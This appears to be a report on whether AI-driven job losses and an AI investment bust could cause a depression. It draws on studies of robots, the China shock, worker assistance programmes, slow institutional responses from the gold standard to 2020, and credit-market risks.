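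exposure = Σ (share of local workers in industry j × new robots per thousand workers in industry j).

If car makers add 30 robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any, a town with 20 per cent of its workers in car-making has an exposure of 6, and a town with 5 per cent has an exposure of 1.5. American firms might automate because their industry is already in trouble, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe.

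Each additional robot per thousand workers lowered local wages by 0.77 per cent and the share of local people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points. That is about six jobs lost per robot, including some in shops and building firms whose customers had less to spend. The areas exposed to robots had not been falling behind between 1970 and 1990, which makes it more likely that robots were the cause.

The national effect is smaller because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods and higher profits. Using a model of trade between zones, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that 3.3 jobs were lost nationally per robot. The country added one robot per thousand workers over fourteen years, so the estimated loss was a third of 1 per cent of jobs. Robots therefore did serious damage in some towns but did not come close to causing a national depression.

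In the model, machines that are only slightly cheaper than people may be the worst for workers. A robot that does $20 worth of work for $18 displaces the same worker as one that does it for $5, but it saves only $2 instead of $15, leaving less money to pay for work elsewhere.

### Why Germany did better

Germany added about 4.6 robots per thousand workers between 1994 and 2014, many more than the United States, without a fall in total employment. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) applied the American method to 402 German districts. They estimate that each robot eliminated 1.7 factory jobs and added 2.0 jobs in other local industries, mainly services that businesses buy, such as computing, cleaning and security.

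Both figures are imprecise, and by the more cautious of the study's two margins of error, either could be due to chance. The estimate for total employment is more informative because it rules out a net loss of six jobs per robot, the local loss in the United States, though not a loss of two or three.

Factory workers in districts with more robots were more likely to stay with their original employer. About three quarters of this increase came from people who moved into a different occupation at the same plant, and the new occupations generally paid better. Those who had to leave typically lost earnings. Factories also hired fewer young people, who started work in services instead or went to university. Young Americans in jobs exposed to AI seem to face something similar now, since most of the decline in their employment has come from reduced hiring.

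Several things may explain the difference between the two countries:

- **Job protection.** In districts with above-average union membership, robots' effect on keeping workers at their plant was twice as large, and the loss of factory jobs was about a third of that elsewhere. Dauth and colleagues treat union membership as a sign of workers' power more generally, including strong works councils, the elected bodies that represent staff within a firm. These districts may differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not prove that unions saved the jobs.
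- **Exports.** The growth in service jobs came mainly from robots in car-making, and Germany sells many of its cars abroad. Like the British cotton mills, these factories could expand without relying on local customers.
- **Few mass layoffs.** German factories shrank largely by hiring less, so local shops did not suddenly lose customers.
- **Outsourcing.** Some of the new service jobs may be old factory jobs under another name. A cleaner who moves from a car maker's payroll to a contractor's counts as one factory job lost and one service job gained.

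Results from other countries also suggest that the American losses were not inevitable. *Does robotization affect job quality?* (2022) describes the effects of robots outside the United States as unclear, with some studies finding higher wages and no change in employment. In France and Spain, firms that adopted robots grew at the expense of their competitors, according to *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026). A firm that automates can therefore hire more people while its industry employs fewer.

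### The China shock

China's share of the world's manufactured exports rose from 3.1 per cent in 1991 to 17.6 per cent in 2015. Economists had expected that no single place in America would suffer much from the resulting losses. If furniture factories closed in Hickory, North Carolina, they thought, the workers would move to other industries or cities.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) found in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* that this had not happened. They compared commuting zones whose industries faced more Chinese competition with those whose industries faced less. To exclude the effects of changes in American demand, they used the growth of China's exports to other rich countries.

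Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but exposed zones still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019. For every 100 factory jobs lost relative to the local population, about 86 fewer people were in work overall. Few people moved away, apart from immigrants and those aged 25 to 39. Government benefits rose but replaced only a small part of the lost income.

Places that depended on a narrow range of industries did worse. Places with few graduates also did worse, because growing industries needed educated workers. Job losses unrelated to trade can also last. Coal regions still had lower employment rates more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980.

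### Did places recover without their workers?

Those results don't show whether the people who lost factory jobs were the same people who were out of work years later. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) uses payroll records to follow individuals from 2000 to 2019. The table shows the effect on a zone whose exposure was one standard deviation higher, a fairly large but not extreme difference.

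| Effect of higher exposure (percentage points) | 2000–2010 | 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs, relative to working-age population in 2000 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs, relative to working-age population in 2000 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs, relative to working-age population in 2000 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of current working-age population with a job | −1.4 | −1.0 |

By 2019 exposed places had gained more jobs than other places, yet a smaller share of their people were working. Both can be true because their populations also grew faster. Suppose a town has 1,000 working-age adults and 700 of them have jobs. If it gains 21 jobs and 45 adults, employment rises to 721 but the employment rate falls from 70 to 69 per cent. The estimated fall in exposed places' employment rate by 2019 could be due to chance, though the fall by 2010 is clearer.

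Most of the new jobs were in health care, schools, shops and restaurants, and went largely to people who had not worked in the local factories. Many of these workers had been too young to work in 2000 or were immigrants in their first American job. Autor and colleagues suggest that pensions and Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, may have helped create local jobs by bringing in federal money to pay for former factory workers' care as they aged. The researchers have not tested this explanation.

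For every 1,000 of the original factory workers in a more exposed zone, about 12 fewer had local factory jobs by 2019 and 16 fewer worked in other zones, but 25 more had other local jobs, so only about three fewer were working at all. According to the study's introduction, exposed workers on average did not recover, but its detailed results show that the gap in employment had mostly closed. The lasting damage was mainly to the kind of work people had. Those who started on low or middle pay became less likely to reach well-paid jobs, and many people moved into industries that generally pay less.

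Even this partial recovery leaves out many older workers, because the calculation drops people when they turn 65. The 2019 figures therefore exclude anyone who was over 45 in 2000, including a machinist who was 50 that year, lost a job soon afterwards and never worked again.

The migration results suggest that displaced people may not move to where jobs are growing. Factory workers in exposed zones became less likely to take a job elsewhere, perhaps partly because falling house prices made it cheaper to stay.

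### How large was the national loss?

The best-known estimates of American jobs lost to Chinese imports range from about 1 million to 2.35 million. AEI's *You Autor Know* (2025), a critique from a free-market think tank, argues that comparisons between places cannot establish a national total. If factory employment falls by 5 per cent in exposed towns and rises by 2 per cent elsewhere because imported parts are cheaper, the gap is 7 percentage points, but the country as a whole could have gained or lost jobs.

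AEI also collects studies that find smaller losses. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel revised the original method and found a 55 per cent smaller effect on factory jobs. Bloom and colleagues looked only at 1997 to 2007 and found a 58 per cent smaller effect, with gains in other local jobs that more than made up for the loss. Feenstra, Ma and Xu estimate that growing exports offset much or all of the damage from imports, though their estimate is imprecise. Without China, American buyers might have imported more from countries such as Vietnam.

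These are good reasons to doubt the larger national totals, but weaker evidence that displaced workers were all right, because a new hospital job in one town does not replace the wage a 50-year-old lost at a factory in another. Autor, Dorn and Hanson accept that the country as a whole gained from trade with China, but calculate that many local economies became poorer even after allowing for cheaper goods.

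The highest estimate of jobs lost to the China shock, 2.35 million between 1999 and 2011, averages about 16,000 a month. Reaching the 1933 unemployment rate in four years would now take a net loss of about 745,000 jobs a month. The China shock shows that job losses far too slow to cause a depression can still do lasting local damage. The white-collar shortfall since April 2023 has averaged 36,000 jobs a month, more than twice the pace of the China shock, but it is probably less concentrated in particular towns, and nobody knows how much of it is due to AI.

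### Health and family life

Researchers have linked Chinese competition to more deaths from drugs and alcohol, fewer marriages among young adults, and more children living in poverty or with a single parent. Local tax revenues also fell, which reduced public services when more people needed them.

Much of this evidence stops around 2007, and Autor and colleagues say the longer-term effects remain unknown. The studies also compare places, so they cannot provide a national total for deaths or broken families. Robots may affect health differently, because they take over some dangerous work. *Does robotization affect job quality?* cites research that found fewer workplace injuries in the United States as robots spread.

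### American help for displaced workers

The United States had a programme for people who lost their jobs to imports, but it reached few of them. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to provide income support, training and help with moving. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, reports that officials approved no applications for more than six years. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, but the approval rate fell from 81 per cent in 1980 to below 15 per cent in the next two years, after the Reagan administration became stricter. From 2004 to 2006, during the China shock, the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training.

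It is harder to tell whether the programme helped the people it did reach, because those who seek training may differ from those who do not. A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica compared participants with other unemployed people and estimated the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. But it followed people for only four years. Participants spent part of that time training instead of earning, and the Great Recession had made jobs scarce.

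Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, made a fairer comparison. Some government investigators approved many more applications than others, and cases were assigned largely by luck, so Hyman could compare similar workers who had lenient and strict investigators. According to Leibenluft, those who received help and retrained earned about $50,000 more over ten years, after giving up roughly $10,000 while in training. The gains faded in states where courses were short. The result strictly applies only to borderline cases, where the choice of investigator could change the decision.

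The programme also included wage insurance, which replaced part of the lost pay for workers over 50 who took a new job at a lower wage. Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared people just above and below the age limit. The insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 per cent in the first two years and added $18,000 to earnings over four years. The researchers estimate that it paid for itself, because people who found work sooner paid more tax and drew fewer benefits.

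Trade Adjustment Assistance could thus help people but did not do so on the scale needed. Congress expanded it in 2009, after most of the factory jobs had gone, and let it lapse in 2022.

Some workers who lost their jobs to trade moved onto disability benefits, and disability payments rose in areas exposed to trade, according to evidence cited in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*. The benefits gave some people an income when they had few other options. But applicants have to show that they cannot do substantial work, and recipients can lose their benefits if they earn too much, so they have little reason to look for another job.

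### Denmark and Germany

Under a system called "flexicurity", Denmark makes it fairly easy for employers to dismiss staff, but pays generous unemployment benefits and expects recipients to train or look for work. In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (2023), Bertheau and colleagues compared displaced workers in seven European countries and found that earnings losses were smallest in Denmark and Sweden, and about three times as large in Italy, Spain and Portugal. This is encouraging, but it does not isolate the effect of flexicurity, since Sweden did equally well with stricter rules on dismissal.

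German works councils try to keep people in their existing firms, and can negotiate with managers over transfers, hours and pay before any layoffs. Retention was higher in strongly unionised districts, which is consistent with the councils having helped, but no clean experiment separates their effect from that of unions or firing costs.

Short-time work lets a German firm that runs short of orders cut everyone's hours instead of dismissing some staff, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. About 1.5 million people were on the scheme at its peak in 2009, when German output fell by more than 5 per cent but unemployment barely rose. The scheme was only partly responsible, because firms also let workers use up overtime they had saved during the boom. Short-time work works best when orders are likely to return. If AI had permanently taken over the work, short-time pay would support workers'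 spending for a while but would not give the firm a reason to keep them.

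## Why institutions adapt late

Congress expanded its help for workers hurt by imports only after most of the factory jobs had gone, and many British weavers died before Parliament did much for people like them. Different scholars blame such delays on leaders who could not imagine an alternative, groups that benefit from delay, laws that change more slowly than technology, or rules that stay the same while the world around them changes. The cause matters for AI because better evidence might change the minds of mistaken leaders but would do little to persuade people who gain from waiting.

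### Leaders who saw no alternative

In *The Gold Standard and the Great Depression* (2000), Eichengreen and Temin argue that governments stayed on gold while their economies collapsed because politicians and central bankers shared a "mentality" in which a sound currency meant a fixed weight of gold. They reinforced this belief by talking to one another. Someone who thinks this way takes falling output as a sign that wages and public spending are still too high, and so sees each failure as a reason for further cuts.

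Britain in 1931 is the best example of institutions adapting late. The Labour cabinet split in August over whether to cut unemployment benefit to restore lenders' confidence, and the government fell. A new government took office to defend the gold standard but abandoned it within a month. A former Labour minister reportedly complained that nobody had told Labour ministers they could do that.

The Swedish economist Gustav Cassel, who was well known at the time, warned throughout the 1920s that central banks competing for gold could cause a worldwide depression. Keynes had also criticized Britain's return to the gold standard in 1925. Leaders therefore had access to an alternative view, and a theory that explains their decisions by the ideas they held has to explain why they ignored it.

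Fear of inflation was probably part of the reason, especially in Germany, where people remembered the hyperinflation of 1923. German unemployment rose from 8 to 30 per cent between 1928 and 1932. The economic historian Knut Borchardt later argued that the government had little room to act differently. *Borchardt Hypothesis*, a reassessment based on a model of the German economy, finds that letting the currency float would have reduced losses of output and jobs without causing high inflation, despite the country's foreign debts. German leaders had no such model, but the result suggests that acting on their fear did more damage than the inflation would have.

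### Groups and rulers who gain from delay

The American economist Mancur Olson blamed organised interests for slow adaptation. Suppose a rule costs ten million households $10 each and gives a thousand firms $50,000 each. The households lose $100 million in total, twice what the firms gain, but no household will spend a week fighting over $10, while each firm can afford to help pay for a lobbyist. Small groups can also see more easily which members are not contributing.

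Olson expected stable countries to accumulate interest groups because such groups take years to form. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) summarises his argument that these groups also make decisions slowly and have crowded agendas. His own evidence came from American states, where those with longer unbroken political histories tended to have more union members and slower income growth. Heckelman's *Explaining the rain* reviewed 25 years of later tests and found broad but not universal support, though only a handful directly tested whether stable societies accumulate more groups.

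Lobbies can also hold back the technology itself. Comin and Hobijn (2009), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, followed 20 technologies in 23 countries over two centuries. They reasoned that lobbies have the strongest incentive to block an invention when it competes with a close older technology, because the older technology's owners have a business to defend. They found that institutions which influence how hard it is to block a technology affected the spread of these inventions much more than the spread of others.

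Organised groups do not always slow adjustment, however. Unions are strong in Denmark and Sweden, where displaced workers lose the least income. Olson partly explained this by arguing that a group that represents much of society has a reason to care about the whole economy, because it bears a large share of the harm it causes.

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that a ruler will block even profitable innovations that threaten the ruler's hold on power. Suppose staying in power is worth 100 to a ruler, and a railway would add 10 to the ruler's income but raise the chance of losing power by 20 percentage points. The expected loss of 20 is larger than the gain of 10, so the ruler blocks the railway. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the rulers of Austria and Russia, who obstructed railways and factories in the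 early nineteenth century because they feared revolution.

This theory fits the 1930s badly. President Herbert Hoover defended the gold standard and lost the 1932 election heavily, so the policy hardly protected his power. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves expect leaders who face strong political competition to allow change, because voters or rivals will otherwise replace them.

### Laws that trail technology

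The sociologist William Ogburn argued in 1922 that technology usually changes first and that law and custom follow later, a gap he called "cultural lag". Kim and Solovey (2022) show in *'The Machine Takes Our Jobs Away'* that his views on technological unemployment grew out of this idea.

Ogburn's most detailed case was compensation for injuries at work. Under the old American law, an injured worker had to sue, and the employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had accepted the risk or been careless, or that a fellow worker was to blame. These rules caused few problems when most people worked on farms or in small workshops. Ogburn judged that industry had outgrown them by 1850–70, but nearly all the state laws that replaced lawsuits with fixed payments came after 1910. About 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910, if accident rates were the same throughout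 as in 1913.

Ogburn gave several reasons for the delay. Most state legislatures met only every two years, the workers who needed the change were only one class among many, and other people would have to pay for it. But Germany passed a compensation law in the 1880s, so the technology did not determine how long the lag lasted.

Research also suggests that the timing of the American laws depended on interests. After a lag of half a century, the laws spread within about ten years. According to *The Adoption of Workers' Compensation in the United States 1900-1930* (1998), this happened once employers, workers and insurers all expected to benefit. Accident risks had risen, and new statutes and court decisions had made it harder for employers to predict what a lawsuit would cost. *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment* describes how unions switched from trying to improve the old system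 to supporting the new one.

To measure a lag, someone also has to decide when the law should have changed. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* notes that critics attacked the concept as subjective but that it stayed popular for decades.

### Rules that stay the same

A law can stop working as intended even if nobody changes its text. If a benefit is fixed in dollars and prices rise by 3 per cent a year, it buys 26 per cent less after ten years. The political scientist Jacob Hacker uses the term "drift" for changes in a policy's effects that occur because its rules stay the same while circumstances change. Opponents of a popular programme can therefore weaken it by blocking updates, which is easier than repealing it and attracts less attention.

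Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, gives the example of American health insurance. In the early 1990s, employers were insuring fewer people and costs were rising fast, so reformers tried to extend public coverage. Employers, insurers and conservative politicians defeated the plan. More families had to bear the cost of illness themselves, even though no programme had been cut.

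The political scientist Paul Pierson had argued, more reassuringly, that welfare states are hard to dismantle because many people depend on them and will fight to keep them. Hacker accepts that most programmes survived, but argues that they covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced. Both can be right. It is harder to tell how much of the drift is deliberate. A law may go without an update simply because nobody can assemble a majority, and Hacker accepts that some drift is accidental.

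Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, conclude that drift is most likely when parties are far apart, many people can veto a law, and few rules update automatically. Drift can also expand a programme, as it did with American disability insurance. The people drift harms form new groups and look for ways around the blocked law, often in places where their opponents have less power. This process is slow, and the workarounds usually create further problems. Major new laws eventually passed in health care and welfare, but not in labour.

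### Protection after the damage

The economic historian Karl Polanyi was more confident that protection would come. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), he described a "double movement" in which markets spread into more of life and people then demand protection from them. In his account, the demand comes from across classes and ideologies, because unregulated markets eventually hurt farmers, manufacturers and even central bankers as well as workers. British factory laws and the worldwide retreat from the gold standard fit this pattern.

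But Polanyi's theory does not specify how soon a response will come, and one that comes after forty years is little use to the people who were hurt first. The theory also does not imply that the response will be humane, since Polanyi regarded fascism as another reaction to the failure of the market economy.

### Leaving the gold standard

The countries that left the gold standard are a fairly good test of these explanations, because they faced the same slump but left at different times. Eichengreen argues in *Golden Fetters* that the gold standard spread the Depression and was the main obstacle to fighting it.

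Britain left the gold standard because it was running out of gold. In the summer of 1931, a banking crisis spread from Austria to Germany, and investors began to withdraw money from London. In September, navy sailors refused orders in protest at pay cuts, which frightened investors further. The government suspended gold payments on 21 September. Policymakers still held to the old ideas, and Britain did not make full use of its monetary freedom until June 1932, according to *Devaluation, Exports, and Recovery from the Great Depression*. Exports gave the recovery its first boost, as the cheaper pound had made them more competitive.

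In the United States, politics mattered more. The country still had large gold reserves when Roosevelt took office in March 1933, despite heavy withdrawals that winter. Farm-state senators wanted higher prices to relieve indebted farmers, and Roosevelt took the country off the gold standard in April. His budget director, Lewis Douglas, reportedly called the move "the end of Western civilization". In January 1934 Roosevelt raised the official price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce.

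France could delay devaluing longest because it had so much gold. Its governments cut public pay and spending by decree in 1935. Even the left-wing Popular Front, which won the 1936 election, had promised not to devalue, but it devalued that autumn after strikes, large pay rises and a new outflow of gold.

Belief in the gold standard explains why Britain, France and the United States all kept to it, but when each left depended on how long it could hold out. Eichengreen and Temin say that mass politics finally overcame this belief, an account that fits France and the United States better than Britain. France's experience also suggests that financial strength can delay reform, because a country with smaller reserves would have had to give up the failing policy sooner.

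Countries that left the gold standard earlier generally recovered earlier, and their industrial output grew faster between 1932 and 1935. In *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, Eichengreen and Sachs (1984) concluded provisionally that each devaluation hurt other countries by making their goods relatively expensive. But they argued that recovery would have come sooner if more countries had devalued.

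Countries can all devalue their currencies against gold at the same time, even though they cannot all devalue against one another. Under a 40 per cent reserve rule, an ounce of gold valued at $20.67 supports about $52 of money, and an ounce valued at $35 supports $87.50. If every country raised its gold price by the same proportion, exchange rates would stay the same and every country could expand its money supply.

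*Devaluation, Exports, and Recovery from the Great Depression* cites Bouscasse (2024), which used modern methods and found that devaluation caused recovery. Christina Romer's *What Ended the Great Depression?* (1992) attributes most of the US recovery to growth in the money supply, which came largely from gold flowing in after the devaluation.

### The repairs of 1933 to 1935

In Roosevelt's first years in office, Congress also passed laws that reformers had sought for decades. Its members had introduced about 150 bills for national deposit insurance since 1886. Many small rural banks wanted it, but large city banks did not want to pay for other banks' mistakes, several state schemes had collapsed, and Roosevelt was sceptical too.

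The bank closures of March 1933 made the old system impossible to defend. In June, Congress passed deposit insurance, which covered up to $2,500 per depositor from January 1934. About 4,000 banks closed in 1933, but only nine insured banks failed in 1934. Insurance was only part of the reason, because many of the weakest banks had already closed and the economy was recovering.

Federal relief grew even faster. In May 1933 Congress granted the states $500 million. That winter a temporary federal agency employed more than four million people, about seven times as many as were on work relief in 1932. Hoover had resisted direct federal relief on principle, so the change of president mattered as much as the size of the emergency.

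Unemployment insurance had been delayed for a different reason. A state that taxed its employers to pay for benefits risked losing them to states that did not, and by the end of 1934 only Wisconsin had passed a law. The Social Security Act of August 1935 addressed this with a federal payroll tax, which reached 3 per cent in 1938. A firm with a taxable payroll of $100,000 owed $3,000, but could subtract up to $2,700 for payments into an approved state scheme. A state that stayed out would therefore save its employers almost nothing, and within two years every state had joined.

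The act also created federal old-age pensions. A month earlier, the National Labor Relations Act had given most private-sector workers an enforceable right to form unions and bargain. The 1933 recovery law had promised the same right, but the promise was hard to enforce and ended when the Supreme Court struck that law down. Many employers ignored the labour act too, until the court upheld it in 1937. Congress left farm and domestic workers out of both the pensions and the labour act.

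The crisis made these reforms possible by weakening several obstacles. Voters gave the Democrats large majorities in 1932 and enlarged them in 1934, and bankers and business leaders had lost much of their authority. Reformers also had plans ready, based on state experiments and foreign schemes. But the worst of the slump was over by the time most of the help arrived. It is therefore not very reassuring that crises can lead to reform, since the reform may not happen without the damage.

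### Fast action in 2008 and 2020

Governments have acted much faster since the Great Depression. After the downturn of 1929, Congress took nearly three years to approve federal loans for relief. When Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, failed on 15 September 2008, Congress approved $700 billion to rescue the financial system by 3 October. The House of Representatives had rejected the plan four days earlier, but reversed its vote after share prices plunged. In February 2009 Congress added a stimulus of $787 billion.

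The response to the pandemic was faster and larger. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and 16 days later President Trump signed a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion, which the Senate had passed by 96 votes to 0. The law sent money to most households, added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and extended them to self-employed people, who normally did not qualify. American households' total income after tax rose in 2020, although unemployment reached nearly 15 per cent in April.

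The response to the 2008 financial crisis is strong evidence against the idea that democracies always respond late. Policymakers had learned from the 1930s. Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve, had studied the bank failures of that decade. Policymakers also had institutions to work through, including unemployment insurance and a central bank that was not tied to gold.

But both shocks were sudden and obvious, and in 2020 few people blamed the unemployed for losing their jobs. Employers wanted help as much as workers did. Most of the measures were also temporary (the extra $600 a week ended after about four months), so politicians did not have to agree on permanent changes to who pays and who receives.

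The record therefore supports the prediction of long hardship more than the prediction of a depression. If AI caused a sudden fall in spending, governments would probably notice it and act. They have been much worse at helping when jobs disappear gradually, in particular places or occupations, while the national economy grows.

### What could delay a response to AI

The damage from AI may be hard to see at first. Chen distinguishes layoffs, which show up in claims for unemployment benefits, and lower pay, which shows up in wage data, from jobs that firms never create. Chen expects the missing jobs to come first and to be the hardest to detect, because there is no event to record. If American employers hired 1 per cent fewer than their usual 5.4 million people a month and nothing else changed, the country would be about 650,000 jobs short after a year. But hiring often changes by more than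 1 per cent from one month to the next anyway.

Experts also disagree about what the existing data mean, as the conflicting studies from the Yale Budget Lab and the Cleveland Fed show. Even the economist Michael Spence, who signed the July 2026 statement on AI, described "a high level of uncertainty about the magnitude and timing of the impacts", according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Leaders in the 1930s were too sure of one idea, whereas the risk now is that honest disagreement gives politicians a reason to wait and gives anyone who benefits from delay a respectable argument for it.

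Lobbying is already under way. In 2025 technology investors and executives set up a political fund called Leading the Future, with more than $100 million, to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. The industry's efforts have not always succeeded. Many technology companies wanted a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in July 2025.

Other groups may slow the adoption of AI. Dockworkers on the US East Coast won limits on port automation in early 2025, and doctors and lawyers can defend licensing rules that require a human to do the work. Comin and Hobijn's findings suggest that such resistance can work when a technology competes directly with an older way of working. Resistance would give governments more time, but mainly by protecting people who are already organised. Young people who never get hired have no union or professional body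 to represent them.

In Acemoglu's framework (*Nobel Lecture*, 2025), a society can change who benefits from technology by dividing the gains differently or by developing different technologies. Delay could therefore do harm even before many people lose their jobs, because firms may already have built their products and workplaces around replacing staff.

Speed is the most serious difference from the past. The economist Anton Korinek, who is on leave at Anthropic, said when the July statement came out that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt but that AI "may give us only a few years". If displacement doubled every year, a programme designed for 50,000 displaced people a month but passed two years later would face 200,000 a month. The payroll data show no such acceleration so far.

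Governments could shorten the delay by passing laws in advance that expand help automatically when conditions worsen. Galvin and Hacker note that policymakers try to include automatic updates because passing a new law is so difficult. But a trigger based on the unemployment rate would miss people who have stopped looking for work, and one based on layoffs would miss the jobs that firms never created.

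## Would banks and credit markets hold?

In the 1930s, bank failures and unpaid debts helped turn a recession into a depression. If AI replaces well-paid workers, some may stop repaying their mortgages, and companies that AI undercuts may default too. If AI earns less than investors expect, the shares and data centres they bought with borrowed money will lose value. Banks are much better protected against such losses than they were in 1930, but investment funds and other lenders outside the banking system are less safe. Central banks may also be slow to cut interest rates if they are fighting inflation.

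### If AI replaces well-paid workers

Chen points to two markets that depend on office workers keeping their salaries: about $13 trillion of American home mortgages and $2.5 trillion of private credit (loans that investment funds make directly to companies). The mortgage figure matches the New York Fed's count of about $13.1 trillion in September 2025. The private credit figure is a worldwide total. Both figures are amounts lent, not estimates of losses.

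Chen is worried about loans that were sound when lenders made them, to people with excellent credit records whose jobs then disappear. In Chen's model, the chance that a borrower defaults within a year is

Φ(−ln r / σ),

where r is income divided by debt payments, σ measures how much income fluctuates, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. Chen's example sets r at 1.5 and σ at 0.2.

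| Fall in income | Income divided by debt payments | Chance of default in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.1% |
| 10% | 1.35 | 6.7% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 18.1% |
| 30% | 1.05 | 40.3% |

Each further loss of income raises the risk of default by more than the one before. But a borrower with an r (the ratio of income to debt payments) of 1.5 spends two thirds of their income on debt, and lenders would not normally give such a borrower a prime mortgage. If debt payments take 40 per cent of income, r is 2.5, and a 30 per cent fall in income raises the chance of default to only about 0.3 per cent. However, the formula understates the risk in one respect, because it assumes that people would keep paying the lender until they had no money left.

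Official data suggest that most homeowners are not close to default. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Federal Reserve's November stability report, says that household debt relative to GDP is below its historical median and that most homeowners have substantial equity. Someone who owes $300,000 on a $500,000 house could lose their job, sell the house for 30 per cent less, and still repay the loan. Car loans look worse, with far more borrowers than usual behind on payments.

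Chen accepts that a wider mortgage crisis would happen only if the lost income was permanent, many similar borrowers lost it together, and they could not refinance or renegotiate. AI could bring about the first two conditions, but the third depends on interest rates and house prices. The trouble would probably start in cities such as San Francisco, Seattle and New York, but local slumps can be severe without spreading. House prices fell by 40 per cent in Detroit in the 2000s and 30 per cent in Houston in the 1980s, and neither slump caused a national crisis by itself.

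If a tenth of American mortgages defaulted and lenders lost 30 per cent of what they were owed on each, the loss would be about $390 billion. Government-backed agencies guarantee more than half of American mortgages, so much of that loss would fall on the state rather than on banks.

Private credit is harder to judge. Funds have lent heavily for buyouts of software companies, assuming their revenues would keep growing. The funds usually value these loans with models and report the results 60 to 90 days late, so losses may stay hidden for months after public market prices have fallen. High debts and weak loan terms were already a problem in this market before AI. But AI could hurt many borrowers at once, so spreading money among them protects a fund less.

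### If AI investment disappoints

AI could also cause a recession without replacing anyone. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This borrowing now makes up about 31 per cent of new debt from creditworthy American companies outside the financial sector, up from less than 6 per cent.

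Many of the obligations do not count as debt. A developer with weak credit can borrow to build a data centre because a large technology company has promised to rent it. A chip maker may promise to pay a lender the difference if used chips fall below a certain value. The Fed counted about $800 billion of ordinary debt at seven large technology companies, plus more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and purchase commitments.

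The $3 trillion figure overstates the burden, because it adds up future payments as if they were all due today. A lease costing $1 billion a year for 15 years counts as $15 billion, but at an interest rate of 6 per cent it is worth about $9.7 billion today. In return, the company gets the use of a data centre.

It is unclear whether these promises make the financial system safer. 信報's *聯儲局調查* reports that the Fed thinks large companies might absorb weaker companies' losses and so protect everybody else. But the same promises could leave the large companies much more exposed than their balance sheets show. Fed governor Michael Barr warned that the complexity could worsen a sell-off because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

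Nersisyan and Wray (2026), in *Plutonomy—the AI Edition—and the Coming Crisis*, compare today's AI financing with the investment trusts of the 1920s, which bought one another's shares. Promoters set up about 186 trusts in 1928 and roughly one a day in early 1929. By 1932 the trusts were almost worthless. Today, a technology company invests in an AI start-up, which spends the money on that company's computing services. The start-up looks more valuable and the investor reports higher sales. Nersisyan and Wray expect debt deflation once investors begin to sell.

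The comparison explains how share prices can push one another up, but it understates the strength of the largest companies. A typical trust owned only securities, whereas large technology companies earn big profits from other businesses, and until 2026 those profits paid for most of their data centres. Smaller developers and AI companies have much less other income.

How much damage a bust does depends heavily on debt. Railways transformed the economy, but the collapse of a railway boom still set off the Panic of 1873. The dot-com bust led to a fairly mild recession, partly because investors had borrowed less, as NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) notes. AI investment was closer to the dot-com boom while companies paid for it out of profits, but borrowing in 2026 has made it more like the railway boom.

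Companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in value in a week in November 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Other markets were largely unaffected, and share prices partly recovered. That is mildly reassuring, but a lasting fall would be a harder test for markets.

Suppose the total value of shares fell by $20 trillion and stayed down, and households spent 3 cents less for each dollar they lost. Their spending would fall by $600 billion, nearly 2 per cent of American GDP. If AI investment of $650 billion a year also halved, GDP would fall by another 1 per cent, or less if the companies mainly cut imports. A combined fall of about 3 per cent would mean a serious recession, but it is only about a tenth of the fall in output from 1929 to 1933. It would become a depression only if it set off widespread defaults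 or a large wave of layoffs.

### Why a bust could speed up automation

AI could lose investors their money and still replace workers. This could happen if AI companies failed because competitors sold equally good AI too cheaply for anyone to make a profit. Employers would then get cheap AI, and new owners could rent out the data centres at low prices, at least until the chips were out of date. If the companies failed because their products did not work, few workers would be displaced.

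A recession would also push employers to cut costs with AI, and reorganising work is less disruptive when there are few orders to fill. Many employers would already have laid people off, so they could automate those jobs instead of rehiring.

The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied this pattern in routine work, such as factory and clerical jobs, which earlier machines and software could often take over. The share of Americans in these jobs fell between 1990 and 2017, and 88 per cent of the decline came during recessions or in the months just before and after them. In earlier decades, routine jobs usually came back after a recession.

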